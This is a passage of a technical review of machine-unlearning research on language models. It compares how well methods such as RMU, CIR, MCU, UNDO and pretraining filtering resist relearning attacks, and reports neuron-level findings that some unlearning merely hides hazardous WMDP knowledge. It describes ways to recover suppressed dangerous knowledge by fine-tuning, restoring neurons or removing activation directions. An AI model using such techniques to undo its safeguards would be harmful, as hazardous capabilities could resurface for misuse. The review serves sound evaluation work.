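Gradient difference and Random Incorrect Answer seemed to erase the birthdays in Deeb and Roger's experiments. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, models unlearned with these methods still answered more than 60% of the questions correctly before retraining, so the methods were evidently applied too weakly for a fair comparison. The gradient ascent result is harder to dismiss, because accuracy fell to the level of guessing and then returned to 87% after retraining. The old file with duplicate names might explain this if Guo and colleagues used it, but so might a difference in training settings. Until someone repeats both experiments with the same data and settings, it is too early to say that fine-tuned facts are generally easy to erase.

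KUnBR, Guo and colleagues' own method, finds the layers in which the forget set produces the largest gradients, puts them back into the original model and unlearns them again there. This is meant to address the risk that a few altered layers might conceal what the rest still contain. KUnBR left far less to recover than the other methods, but this doesn't show in Guo and colleagues' recovery scores, which are accuracy after RTT minus accuracy before it. NPO and KUnBR both score 7.0 points, although NPO's gain was small only because it had removed so little.

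The last column of the table divides by the original model's accuracy without retraining, so it differs slightly from Deeb and Roger's measure.

### Attempts to make the test fail

RTT may succeed only because the models suppress facts crudely. If a model suppresses all birthdays, retraining it on some of them can undo that one behavior and bring back the rest. But if it suppresses only Aidan Li's birthday and still gives everyone else's, retraining on other people's birthdays might not recover it.

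Deeb and Roger built a model to test this. They froze the second half of its layers and trained the first half on random birthdays until the model got 98% of them right. Then they froze the first half and applied gradient difference to the second, using some birthdays as the forget set and others as the retain set. The facts had to remain in the weights because unlearning did not change the layers that had learned them. The two sets differed only in the people they named, so the model had to learn whose birthdays to suppress.

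The best unlearned model, produced after many attempts, answered 35% of the questions about forgotten birthdays correctly and 82% of those about retained ones. RTT quickly raised accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 83%, about the same as on the retained ones, so the retraining seems to have undone nearly all of the selective hiding. The 15 points that RTT did not recover match the drop in accuracy that unlearning had caused on the retained birthdays.

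This experiment also makes the earlier result for gradient difference more convincing, because it shows that RTT can recover random birthdays after gradient difference when they are certainly still in the model. RTT recovered almost none in the ordinary experiment, and a likely explanation is that ordinary gradient difference, which could change every layer, had erased most of them. However, putting the knowledge in one half of a model and a filter in the other is artificial, and Deeb and Roger say it is unclear how far the result carries over to more natural cases.

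They also tried RTT on a model protected by RepNoise, a defence that makes fine-tuning harder. When they searched widely over learning rates and training lengths, the protected model became as accurate as the unprotected one did after the same retraining.

Deeb and Roger expect RTT to fail if each fact is hidden in a different part of the model, such as a different layer. Retraining on T would then leave the facts in V hidden. The birthday experiment does not rule out this failure, because all the facts were hidden in the same half of the model.

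The test also can't be used for skills such as programming, because it requires independent facts. It takes a lot of work, too. Each unlearned model needs twelve fine-tuning runs, one for each combination of six learning rates and two choices of V, and looking for attacks other than RTT takes still more work.

### Lost items also return in simple networks

Training on T may bring back V even if the model was not suppressing it, because the same effect occurs in small neural networks that have simply forgotten. Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, trace the observation to work by Hinton and Sejnowski in 1986. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, investigated it in a network with ten inputs, a middle layer of 100 units and ten outputs.

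They trained the network on 100 random associations, each linking one string of ten binary digits to another. After 1,300 passes it reproduced them all perfectly. Then they trained it on five new associations, which damaged its memory of the old ones, and retrained it on 50 of the original 100. At first, its performance on the other 50 improved almost as much as its performance on the retrained 50. The same happened even when they retrained it on only ten.

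The associations were random, so the ones in the retraining set contained no information about the rest. Hinton and Plaut explain the recovery by the fact that each association is stored across many weights, which it shares with other associations. Learning the five new items had pushed all these weights away from their old values. Retraining on some of the old items pushed them back, which helped the others too.

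In a network with two weights, the pairs of weights for which a given association is correct form a straight line. If the network has learned two associations, its weights are at the point where their lines cross. Random noise of a fixed size moves the weights to a point on a circle around that crossing. Retraining on one association then moves them straight towards its line, and from most points on the circle this also brings them closer to the other line.

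With more items the small benefits add up. For a network without a middle layer, Hinton and Plaut calculate that retraining on one association improves another, on average, a quarter as much as direct practice would. When the network retrains on 50 at once, an association that was left out initially improves by this fraction of the improvement in a practised one:

$$\frac{50\times 0.25}{1+49\times 0.25}\approx 0.94$$

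The same formula gives 0.77 for ten associations. The effect fades as retraining continues.

Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, proved a more lasting version of this effect for networks whose output is a weighted sum of their inputs. If random noise causes the forgetting, relearning some items is more likely than not to improve memory of the rest, and under mild conditions that probability approaches 1 as the number of weights grows. In a simulation with 100 weights, relearning 50 of 100 items roughly halved the error on the other 50. Stone and Jupp also proved that learning entirely new items helps less than relearning old ones. But Harvey and Stone found that the first training pass on five unrelated new items improved memory of the old ones in 241 of 380 runs, although by the fifth pass fewer than half the runs showed an improvement.

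These experiments support Deeb and Roger's inference that a model that recovers facts still had knowledge of them, because random associations can come back only if the weights still hold some trace of them. They also suggest that an unlearned model may recover facts even if no switch-like mechanism ever hid them. Unlearning may have distorted weights that many facts share, and RTT may undo that distortion.

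#### A case in which retraining makes things worse

Recovery in these networks depends on how the forgetting happened. Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, replaced the random noise with decay, in which every weight shrinks towards zero by the same proportion. They proved that after this decay, relearning some items worsens performance on the others, on average.

Suppose every weight shrinks to half its value, so that the network's answers also shrink to half of what they should be. No knowledge is lost, because doubling every weight would restore every answer exactly. But in a network with 100 inputs, relearning 50 of 100 items then roughly doubles the average squared error on the other 50. A tester would see no recovery on V and might conclude that the knowledge was gone.

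No current unlearning method simply shrinks all the weights, and a large language model is far more complicated than a weighted sum. But the example still proves that RTT can fail completely in some networks even though all the information is still there and easy to recover by other means.

### Newer methods under the same test

Several later studies train a model on some forgotten facts and test it on others, but not all of them check that the two sets of facts are independent. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 10% of its forget set. In the worst case, accuracy on the remaining questions rose from 0% to more than 60%. Some of this gain may be new learning, because different questions can draw on the same fact.

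*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) comes closer to using independent facts by retraining on two topics and testing on three others, since facts from one topic are unlikely to give away those from another. After unlearning with a method called JensUn, the model answered 3 of 60 held-out questions correctly after 200 steps of retraining, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. The rise could reflect a little surviving knowledge or better guessing.

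#### Avoiding what facts have in common

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, follow Deeb and Roger's test most closely. Their explanation of why other methods fail resembles Hinton and Plaut's. They calculated the weight changes that would make a small Llama model forget that Paris is the capital of France, and found that these changes weakened its memory that Madrid is the capital of Spain 84% as much as its memory of the Paris fact. Most of the unlearning had affected what the two facts share, such as the notion of a capital. An attacker's training data also contain these shared elements, so fine-tuning on other facts repairs them.

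CIR is meant to change only what is specific to each fact. A weight update normally combines the activations that enter a layer with the gradients, which indicate how the layer's output should change. Before combining them, CIR removes the average from both, along with the 24 most common patterns in the activations and the 36 most common in the gradients. The remainder should be mostly specific to the fact. Sondej and Yang pair this with a loss that makes the outputs of certain layers as unlike the original outputs as possible. They stop once the model's loss on ordinary text has risen by 0.1%.

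In a test of the unlearning method CIR, researchers unlearned facts from a further filtered version of WMDP-Deduped in Llama-3.1-8B, retrained the model on 80% of them for 100 passes and tested it on the other 20%. After retraining, CIR's reduction in accuracy was 80 times that of the best earlier method on biology questions and 30 times on cybersecurity questions. These ratios are large because the earlier methods barely lowered accuracy. Biology accuracy can fall by only about 40 points before it reaches chance, so the best earlier method must have lowered it by at most about half a point.

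The facts in the two groups should be nearly independent, because Sondej and Yang started from Deeb and Roger's dataset and used the same split. But questions can share clues even when they share no facts. Sondej and Yang examined 28 of the cybersecurity questions and found that the right answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 where the attack had raised accuracy, and in one of the other seven. A model that had only learned to pick the longest option would therefore score 43% on these questions, compared with 25% by chance. Some of the apparent recovery may be better test-taking, which would make CIR look worse than it is, but the sample is too small for the percentages to be precise.

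Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated the test on three datasets. They also added their own method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which excludes the strongest patterns in the activations from the unlearning loss calculation. In the table, CIR again includes Sondej and Yang's loss, and the values in the last column are divided by the original model's accuracy without retraining.

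| Dataset and original accuracy | Method | Before RTT | After RTT | Recovery after subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity, 57.6% | RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 91% |
| | CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 37% |
| | CIR with MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 20% |
| WMDP biology, 64.0% | RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 64% |
| | CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 12% |
| | CIR with MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 4% |
| Years, 68.4% | RMU | 33.0% | 64.3% | 91% |
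| | CIR | 32.7% | 39.4% | 33% |
| | CIR with MCU | 25.9% | 30.9% | 14% |

CIR clearly improves on RMU, including on Years, which Sondej and Yang had not used. It also does less damage, keeping the model's MMLU score within half a point of its original 65.1% on all three datasets, while RMU lowered it by 8 to 20 points. After CIR, though, retraining still seems to recover about a third of the knowledge of dates and cybersecurity. Adding MCU lowers that share further, and in biology the retrained model scores about as well as guessing.

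Xiao and colleagues' own theory gives a reason not to equate that low score with ignorance. They measure how far retraining reverses the effect of unlearning along each pattern *k* in the activations, and estimate it as

$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r)$$

where σ²ₖ is how much the activations vary along that pattern, *T*ᵣ is the number of retraining steps and *c* is a positive constant. A pattern with a hundredth of the variance needs a hundred times as many steps to recover to the same extent. MCU deliberately moves the effect of unlearning into these slow patterns. By this formula alone, it makes recovery take longer without preventing it. Xiao and colleagues add that in practice the attacker's training signals along weak patterns tend to cancel out, so even unlimited retraining would not reliably restore them. That would make the knowledge very hard to recover by fine-tuning, but it would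 not prove that the weights no longer contain it.

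## How knowledge can stay in the weights while the answers disappear

Training a model to give different answers can leave whatever produced the old ones unchanged. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this by training a model to match the outputs of a second model that never had the knowledge, which are a perfect target for unlearning. They then checked whether the first model had lost the knowledge too. They used models small enough to train from scratch.

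### Copying a model that never knew

In one experiment, the researchers pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, then tried to remove its knowledge of Korean. They trained a control model of the same design on the English alone. In another, they trained a model on the four basic arithmetic operations, then tried to remove multiplication and division. The control trained for the same 1,000 steps, with more English text in place of the multiplication and division problems.

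Instead of applying an ordinary unlearning method, they trained the model that had the skill to imitate the control. If the control gives a possible next token *w* the probability *P*(*w*) and the imitator gives it *Q*(*w*), the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_w P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model's outputs. The researchers trained a model to imitate the control on text from both the retain set and the forget set. The loss, which is zero only if the two models agree on every token, fell almost to zero. They also distilled the control into a second model, which started from random weights.

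Finally, they trained all three models on the forget set for 500 steps at several learning rates and compared each model's fastest relearning.

| Model | Where its weights started before the imitation | Relearning of the removed skill |
|---|---|---|
| Never-trained control | No imitation | Slow |
| Imitator with a random start | Random values | About as slow as the control |
| Imitator that once had the skill | The weights of a model with the skill | Much faster |

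The imitator that once had the skill learned it faster than the other two models at every learning rate. All three trained on the same data, so the data cannot explain the difference. Imitation doesn't explain it either, because the imitator that started from random weights was slower. The three models gave nearly the same outputs before this training, so the advantage must have come from the weights.

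The head start in Korean could have another source. The fast imitator had trained on twice as much text as the control, and practice in any second language might help a model learn Korean faster. Pretraining a model on English and Turkish, then training it to imitate the control, would show how much of the advantage came from Korean itself. This explanation is weaker for arithmetic, where the head start appeared even though both models had trained for the same number of steps.

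Two models that give the same answers therefore don't necessarily have the same knowledge. A method could get a perfect forget quality score on TOFU and still leave the facts in the weights.

### How the old weights survive

A model with two weights shows how this can happen. It multiplies its input by *a* and the result by *b*, so for an input of 1 it outputs *ab*. Suppose the right answer is 1, and the model has learned it with *a* = 1.25 and *b* = 0.8. Unlearning then trains it to output 0, with the loss ½(*ab*)² and a step size of 0.1. Each step changes *b* in proportion to *a*, and *a* in proportion to *b*, so the smaller weight shrinks faster. When the output is practically zero, so is *b*, but *a* is still about 0.94.

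A fresh model with both weights at 0.01 also outputs practically zero (0.0001). If both models then train on the right answer, the suppressed model's output passes 0.5 after 7 steps and the fresh model's after 48. The suppressed model is faster because it only has to regrow *b*, and the large *a* makes each step on *b* large. The fresh model has to grow both weights, and each step is tiny while both are tiny.

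Training the suppressed model for longer on the target 0 would hardly change this. Once the output is zero, the loss is zero, so the gradient vanishes and *a* stays where it is. The same applies to any method that trains only on outputs, because once the outputs are right, there is no gradient to remove the knowledge still in the weights. Lee and colleagues conclude that such training is probably not enough to make unlearning robust.

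### A student that starts from random weights

The imitator with a random start has no leftover *a*. Everything it learns has to come through the teacher's outputs, so an ability that the teacher has but never shows gives the student nothing to copy. For a single fact *Y*, write θ_S for the student's weights and *O* for the teacher's outputs on the training text. Then

$$I(\theta_S;Y)\le I(O;Y)$$

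provided that the text and the random starting weights reveal nothing about *Y*. Ordinary pretraining text doesn't strictly meet this condition, because it may mention the fact. But the student learns to reproduce the teacher's predictions, not the next word of the text, so it gains little by storing the fact.

A developer who needs unlearning doesn't have a model that was never trained on the forget set to use as a teacher. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced that control with models unlearned using gradient difference, RMU or MaxEnt. MaxEnt trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next tokens on the forget set. They distilled each unlearned model into a student with random starting weights. The students relearned Korean or multiplication and division more slowly than their teachers did, in some cases almost as slowly as the control.

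The student that learned arithmetic from the RMU model had the least impressive result. Its teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems and only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the MaxEnt teacher. A teacher that retains traces of a skill can pass them on, because the student copies the teacher's whole sets of probabilities and not just its final answers. Knowledge may therefore be transferred even if the teacher never gives the right answer but always makes it a little too probable.

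Distillation makes apparent ignorance more useful than it is in an ordinary unlearned model. If the teacher's outputs on the training text contain no trace of a fact, the student won't learn that fact from them, even if the teacher's weights still encode it. The developer still has to check the teacher's output probabilities, not just its answers.

### Damage and repair

Distillation into a random start is expensive because the student has to learn almost everything again. Lee and colleagues' cheaper version, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), damages the unlearned model and then repairs it. It changes the weights to

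$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

where *N* is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network. With α = 0 the model stays as it was, and with α = β = 1 it becomes a completely new one. The damaged model then learns from the undamaged unlearned model until it regains at least 95% of that model's performance on the retain set, or has gone once through the pretraining text.

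The researchers tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.8 with β = 0.1. They scored each result on a scale where 0 means relearning as fast as after unlearning alone, and 1 means relearning as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. In the language experiment, robustness rose roughly in proportion to the compute used for repair, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. The arithmetic experiment required an α of at least 0.55.

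At its strongest, UNDO matched the filtered model's robustness with 60–80% of the compute. In the graphs of this trade-off, compute means the number of training steps, which leaves out the work of running the teacher during distillation. A training step takes roughly three times as much computation as running a model, so a teacher of the same size adds about a third to every step. On that estimate, UNDO used 80–107% of the filtered model's computation, and most of the reduction disappears. UNDO still has the advantage that the developer has to label only about 0.01% of the pretraining data as wanted or unwanted, whereas filtering requires going through all of it.

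The noise contributes surprisingly little to UNDO's robustness. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the setting Lee and colleagues used to compare UNDO with other methods, each weight keeps 40% of its old value, and the noise is added at only 6% of its normal strength. Much of the information about the old skill must still be in the weights at that stage. The gain in robustness probably comes from the repair, which rewrites the damaged network but restores only the abilities present in the teacher's outputs.

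With those settings, UNDO withstood 500 steps of relearning better than several other defences, including RepNoise and SAM, which looks for weights where small changes barely affect the loss. These defences had looked good before the attack, but on arithmetic and Korean they deteriorated much more than UNDO.

The results on WMDP are less clear. Lee and colleagues applied MaxEnt or RMU to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, and then applied UNDO with α = 0.25 and β = 0. UNDO slowed relearning in every configuration they tested, across seven kinds of attack, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88% on average. Other methods balanced robustness and general ability about as well. They suspect that the repair was too short, because it used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

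These settings multiply every weight by 0.75, the kind of decay that Stone and Jupp studied, and add no noise. Dividing by 0.75 would bring back the unlearned model exactly, so the model could only have lost knowledge during the short repair that started from these scaled weights. Slower relearning shows that UNDO made the knowledge harder to reach by fine-tuning, but it is weak evidence that the repair overwrote that knowledge.

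### What unlearning changes inside a model

Relearning speed can show that something remains in the weights but not what form it takes. Shone and Dunlap found that 14 of 23 unlearned models still ranked most of the right answers first. They also looked at how the unlearning had lowered the models' scores, and concluded that most of the methods they tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

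They work with individual neurons. As a language model processes a text, its layers pass along a list of numbers. Each neuron adds its own fixed list of numbers to it, multiplied by how strongly the neuron fires. A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), argues that a neuron is easier to understand from what it adds than from what makes it fire. For instance, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper and the evangelist is John, and in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely.

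#### Noise that the topic sets off

The methods that do best on the standard WMDP test seem to work like a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular kind of input. Infobae reports that after unlearning, certain neurons fire 20 to 100 times more strongly on text about cybersecurity but stay weak on other text. Their output adds noise to the running list of numbers, which is close to what RMU's loss explicitly trains for. The noise disrupts the calculation of the answer, so the score can drop even if no stored fact changes.

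WMDP's design may favour mechanisms that hide answers without removing the knowledge. The forget set doesn't contain many of the tested facts, so a method that precisely erased only what the set contains would leave those facts intact and score poorly. A method that disrupts everything resembling cybersecurity also lowers accuracy on facts outside the forget set. According to Infobae, the researchers hold a similar view, that a technique that really erased the dangerous information might not do well on today's tests.

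#### Suppression near the end

Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR affect the models differently. The model seems to work out the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it shortly before the output. According to a Chinese press account, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), this happens because some neurons that were already active on every kind of text now fire 3 to 50 times more strongly, or hundreds of times after TAR.

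Because these neurons respond to all text, the suppression damages other subjects too, which fits the general effect of gradient ascent on models. The suppression also explains how a method can keep lowering the probability of the old answers without changing the layers that produce them. Similarly, in the model with two weights, *b* went to zero but *a* did not.

#### Undoing the change without retraining

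In some of the models, Shone and Dunlap restored a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the lost answers returned to first place. According to Infobae, restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. The recovery therefore depended on which neurons were restored, and the neurons the researchers selected were a cause of the failure.

The restored settings come from a model that knew the answers, so restoring them might put knowledge back instead of uncovering it, an objection Feng and colleagues raise to other attacks. A few dozen neurons in a model of this size have hundreds of thousands of weights between them, plenty to hold the answers to the test's 1,987 questions. But models don't seem to store facts so compactly. 凤凰网 reports that for 15 of 18 facts examined in the companion study, the researchers had to change between 44 and 273 neurons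 to remove a single fact. A few dozen neurons therefore seem much more likely to block access to many facts about cybersecurity than to contain them.

An experiment on two other unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, largely avoids the objection. On questions about cybersecurity, unlearning had shifted the models' activations in one common direction. When the researchers removed only the part of the activations along this direction, the right answer ranked first on 72–84% of questions, up from 32–47%. This edit was the same for every question and only took something away, so it could hardly have supplied hundreds of separate answers.

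The figure of 14 out of 23 may also be a minimum, because the ranking can miss knowledge when enough noise covers it. If the shares for K-FADE and CUT refer to the same questions as the main result, these models ranked the right answer first less than half the time and belong to the nine that seemed cleaner. Yet most of their right answers came back when the researchers removed one direction.

The companion study also suggests what a model does when a fact is unavailable. When the researchers interfered with the neurons involved in recalling that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model used the clues it still had to make a plausible guess: Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. An unlearned model behaves differently from one that merely lacks a fact if it produces gibberish or makes the right answer *less* likely than an uninformed guess would.

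Complete removal may still be possible, since the results apply to particular models and methods, as Inc. Russia points out. But they suggest that removal is difficult because many neurons contribute to each fact, and the same neurons contribute to other facts. For example, changing the "John" neuron to remove a fact about password cracking could also affect the model's knowledge of the Gospels.

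### Would an ignorant model rank the right answer first?

A model that ranks four options will sometimes put the right one first without knowing the answer. Before treating a high share of right answers as evidence of remaining knowledge, a tester needs to know how often a model without that knowledge would rank the right option first. This rate is 25% if the wording gives no clues, but it may well be higher.

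People who write multiple-choice questions often make the right option more precise or more natural than the wrong ones, so a model that has only learned what well-written technical English looks like may prefer it. Length also matters, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Long answers therefore tend to get lower scores than short ones, unless the tester averages over the number of tokens. In a small set of WMDP cybersecurity questions that Sondej and Yang examined, the right option was often the longest, so the choice of scoring method could move the result in either direction.

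Another reason is how the questions were chosen. The main result covers only questions that the original model had answered correctly, and some of those answers must have been lucky. Take the Zephyr-7B model in Li and colleagues' experiments, which got 44.0% right in cybersecurity before unlearning. Suppose it knew a share *k* of the answers and guessed the rest with a 25% chance of success:

$$k+\frac{1-k}{4}=0.44$$

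This gives *k* ≈ 0.25, so about 42% of its correct answers were guesses. If unlearning removed everything the model knew but left its preferences for certain wordings unchanged, and those preferences had produced the guesses, it would make the same guesses again and rank the right option first on 42% of the selected questions. If the new guesses were instead unrelated to the old ones, the share would be close to 25%.

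The criterion for the 14 models was more than half, which is above both figures. But a model that only just passed may have scored little more than an ignorant model would. Neither Infobae nor 凤凰网 gives a baseline from a model without the knowledge, or the margin by which each of the 14 passed. The evidence from K-FADE and CUT is stronger on this point, because a model could not plausibly reach 72–84% by guessing.

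The ideal control would be a never-trained model. A cheaper one is to hide the question and see how often the right option still comes first. A tester can also correct for each option's general appeal by ranking the options on

$$\log P(a\mid q)-\log P(a)$$

where *P*(*a* | *q*) is the probability of answer *a* after question *q*, and *P*(*a*) is its probability without the question. An option that the model prefers because it sounds natural gets a high value in both terms, and the preference roughly cancels out. What remains depends on the question, although that can include general reasoning as well as the forgotten fact.

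A smaller study, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, uses other controls to examine six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each unlearned on WMDP biology with a different method. It tests whether removing one direction from the activations brings knowledge back. For comparison, it removes one matched direction, and random directions to check whether removing any direction would help. It also fine-tunes an unlearned model and the base Llama model on the same unrelated text to check whether the fine-tuning helps any model. But the base model has learned the biology, so it can't show how a model that never learned it would rank the answers.

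Ranking the full text of the answers revealed more than choosing letters did in Shone and Dunlap's study, but often less in Feng and colleagues' relearning experiments, which supports their advice to report several formats.

Even with a perfect baseline, ranking would show only that a model recognises an answer. That helps someone who already has a short list of candidates and access to the model's probabilities, but someone who doesn't know what to look for needs the model to produce the answer. Infobae notes that the study didn't examine whether any of the models could help with an attack. The ranking also matters for distillation. An unlearned model that still ranks the right answer first, even if it doesn't give it, would be a poor teacher, because a student trained on its probabilities would learn the ranking too.

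### Why retraining reverses the change

Xiao and colleagues argue that unlearning mostly changes activations along a few strong patterns that many facts share, and that retraining easily reverses these changes. The single direction in K-FADE and CUT may be an extreme case of this.

They recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and used principal component analysis to break them down into separate patterns, ordered by how much the activations vary along each. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, followed by a long tail of minor components. For each component *k*, write *o* for the activation in the original model, *u* for the activation after unlearning and *r* for the activation after retraining. The recovery ratio is

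$$\frac{u_k-r_k}{u_k-o_k}$$

If the activation fell from 10 to 2 in unlearning and rose to 9 in retraining, the ratio is 7/8, meaning that retraining reversed about 88% of the drop. Gradient ascent changed the dominant components most, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. The minor components changed less, but retraining reversed a smaller share of their change.

A single layer shows why. Let the layer multiply its incoming activations **x** by a matrix of weights *W*. A training step on one text subtracts η**gx**ᵀ from *W*, where η is the step size and **g** is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For another text, with incoming activations **x**′, the layer's output then changes by

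$$-\eta\,(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{x}')\,\mathbf{g}$$

The product **x**·**x**′ measures how much the two texts' activations overlap, and strong shared patterns dominate it. If both texts have a value of 10 on one pattern and 1 on another, the strong pattern contributes 100 and the weak one 1. An unlearning step on one fact therefore affects other facts mainly through the patterns they share, as Sondej and Yang saw with the capitals of France and Spain. Retraining on some of the forgotten facts acts through the same patterns, so it also restores forgotten facts that aren't in the retraining data.

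Xiao and colleagues' formula for how fast each component recovers uses a linear approximation of how the model learns. It also assumes that the attacker's texts have the same dominant components as the forget set. That assumption is reasonable for RTT, where both come from the same list of questions, but it may not hold if an attacker uses very different text.

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) applies this idea to the unlearning loss. With RMU, for example, the loss becomes the squared distance between the large random vector *c*·**u** and what remains of the activations after removing their average and strongest components. On its own, this change makes hardly any difference on WMDP cybersecurity, which suggests that shared components aren't the only reason for RMU's weakness. The original model scored 57.6% on these questions and 65.1% on MMLU.

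| Method | Accuracy before RTT | Accuracy after RTT | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 64.7% |
| Sondej and Yang's loss, without CIR | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| The same loss with MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |

MCU lowers accuracy after retraining by less than one point with RMU and by about four points with Sondej and Yang's loss. It helps much more when combined with CIR.

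The equation for a single layer suggests why the two are needed together. MCU changes the loss and so mainly affects **g**, the direction in which the output moves. It leaves **x** unchanged, and **x** still overlaps strongly with the activations on other texts, so the change spreads to every related fact and retraining on any of them can undo it. CIR removes the common patterns from both **x** and **g**. Xiao and colleagues note that MCU's weight updates need not stay strictly within the minor components.

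A model that resists retraining after CIR and MCU may still hold the knowledge. The most direct way to check would be to repeat the test Shone and Dunlap ran on K-FADE and CUT. A researcher would measure how unlearning shifted the model's activations, remove that shift without retraining, and see whether the right answers rank first again. If they do, the method has hidden the knowledge where fine-tuning is slow to reach it.

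## Models trained without the knowledge as the standard of comparison

A model that never saw the material is the natural standard for ignorance, because we know from its training record that it is ignorant and don't have to infer this from its behaviour. Its responses to prompting, probing and retraining show how an ignorant model behaves under each test.

To produce a model that lacks knowledge normally learned in pretraining, the developer has to remove the relevant material from the pretraining text and train a whole new model on the rest. Researchers call this pretraining filtering. The model may still learn some of the material, because a modern corpus contains hundreds of millions of documents and some unwanted ones get through.

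### The Deep Ignorance models

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford used a two-stage filter to remove the kind of biology that WMDP tests. A large language model first listed key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. More than 90% of the documents in the training corpus contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. A small classifier checked the rest. The researchers had fine-tuned it on about 198,000 labelled documents to distinguish the unwanted biology from ordinary biology and other text. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

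The researchers trained models with two versions of this filter. The strong version skips the classifier and discards every document the word list catches, which is 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase on selected text. The weak version is the same in the main phase but uses the classifier in the final phase, where it discards only 4.96%. Both versions discard a lot of harmless scientific text to avoid missing dangerous text.

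All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The unfiltered one scored about 50% on WMDP biology, but this is weak evidence of substantial knowledge because always choosing the longest option scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore built two stricter tests. One keeps only the 868 questions that other language models could not guess from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and shows the model each answer separately, then compares the answers' probabilities, adjusted for length.

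The filtered models scored no better than chance on the second test. They scored somewhat above chance on the multiple-choice test, but well below the unfiltered model. They were not noticeably worse on general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking, a method related to RMU, to the unfiltered model. It trains small added matrices so that the activations on dangerous text point at right angles to the original ones, while those on harmless text stay the same. A second version also trains the model to resist changes to its activations that would bring the knowledge back. Before any tampering, these models showed about as little of the knowledge as the filtered ones, and slightly less on multiple-choice questions.

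### What fine-tuning did to them

The main attack trained each model on WMDP's biology forget set twice, for a total of about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with existing safeguards added after pretraining.

Fine-tuning on the forget set can teach a model the answers, so a rise in a filtered model's score measures learning. A circuit-broken model's score also reflects whatever knowledge was still in its weights, so the gap between the two models' curves corresponds to Ebbinghaus's savings.

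The researchers also fine-tuned the same models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which is a milder attack than fine-tuning on the forget set and gives cleaner evidence. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their biology knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change. General encyclopedia text can hardly have taught hundreds of specialist answers, and if it had only made the models better at taking the test, the filtered models should have improved too. Most of the recovered knowledge must therefore have been in the circuit-broken models' weights before this fine-tuning. Łucki and colleagues had no such control when they restored an RMU model's accuracy with five samples.

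O'Brien and colleagues infer from this gap that methods applied after pretraining usually fail to change a model's internal knowledge deeply, whereas filtering stops that knowledge from forming. They also cite the argument that a model that resists many kinds of tampering probably "fundamentally lacks neural circuitry" for the unwanted behaviour. That argument is unnecessary for the filtered models, since their training record already shows that they were trained on little of the material. The experiment establishes that ignorant models of this kind relearn slowly. To infer ignorance from slow relearning, one would also have to rule out other causes of slow relearning.

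The filtered models were also vulnerable to further fine-tuning. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe the same 10,000 steps as the amount needed to recover the lost performance, and estimate that one such run costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this amount of training is small in absolute terms, because anyone who can manage 100 steps can manage several thousand. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good training text. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material should be harder to collect.

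One failed experiment also shows how a relearning curve can mislead. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the forget set with false biology, hoping that training on it would make the filtered models even harder to teach. Instead, it often raised their scores. The models couldn't have learned correct answers from false statements, unless the rewriting left some true ones in place. The researchers suspect that training on text that resembled biology made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions. Some of the improvement after training on the real forget set may have the same cause.

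### Information supplied in the prompt

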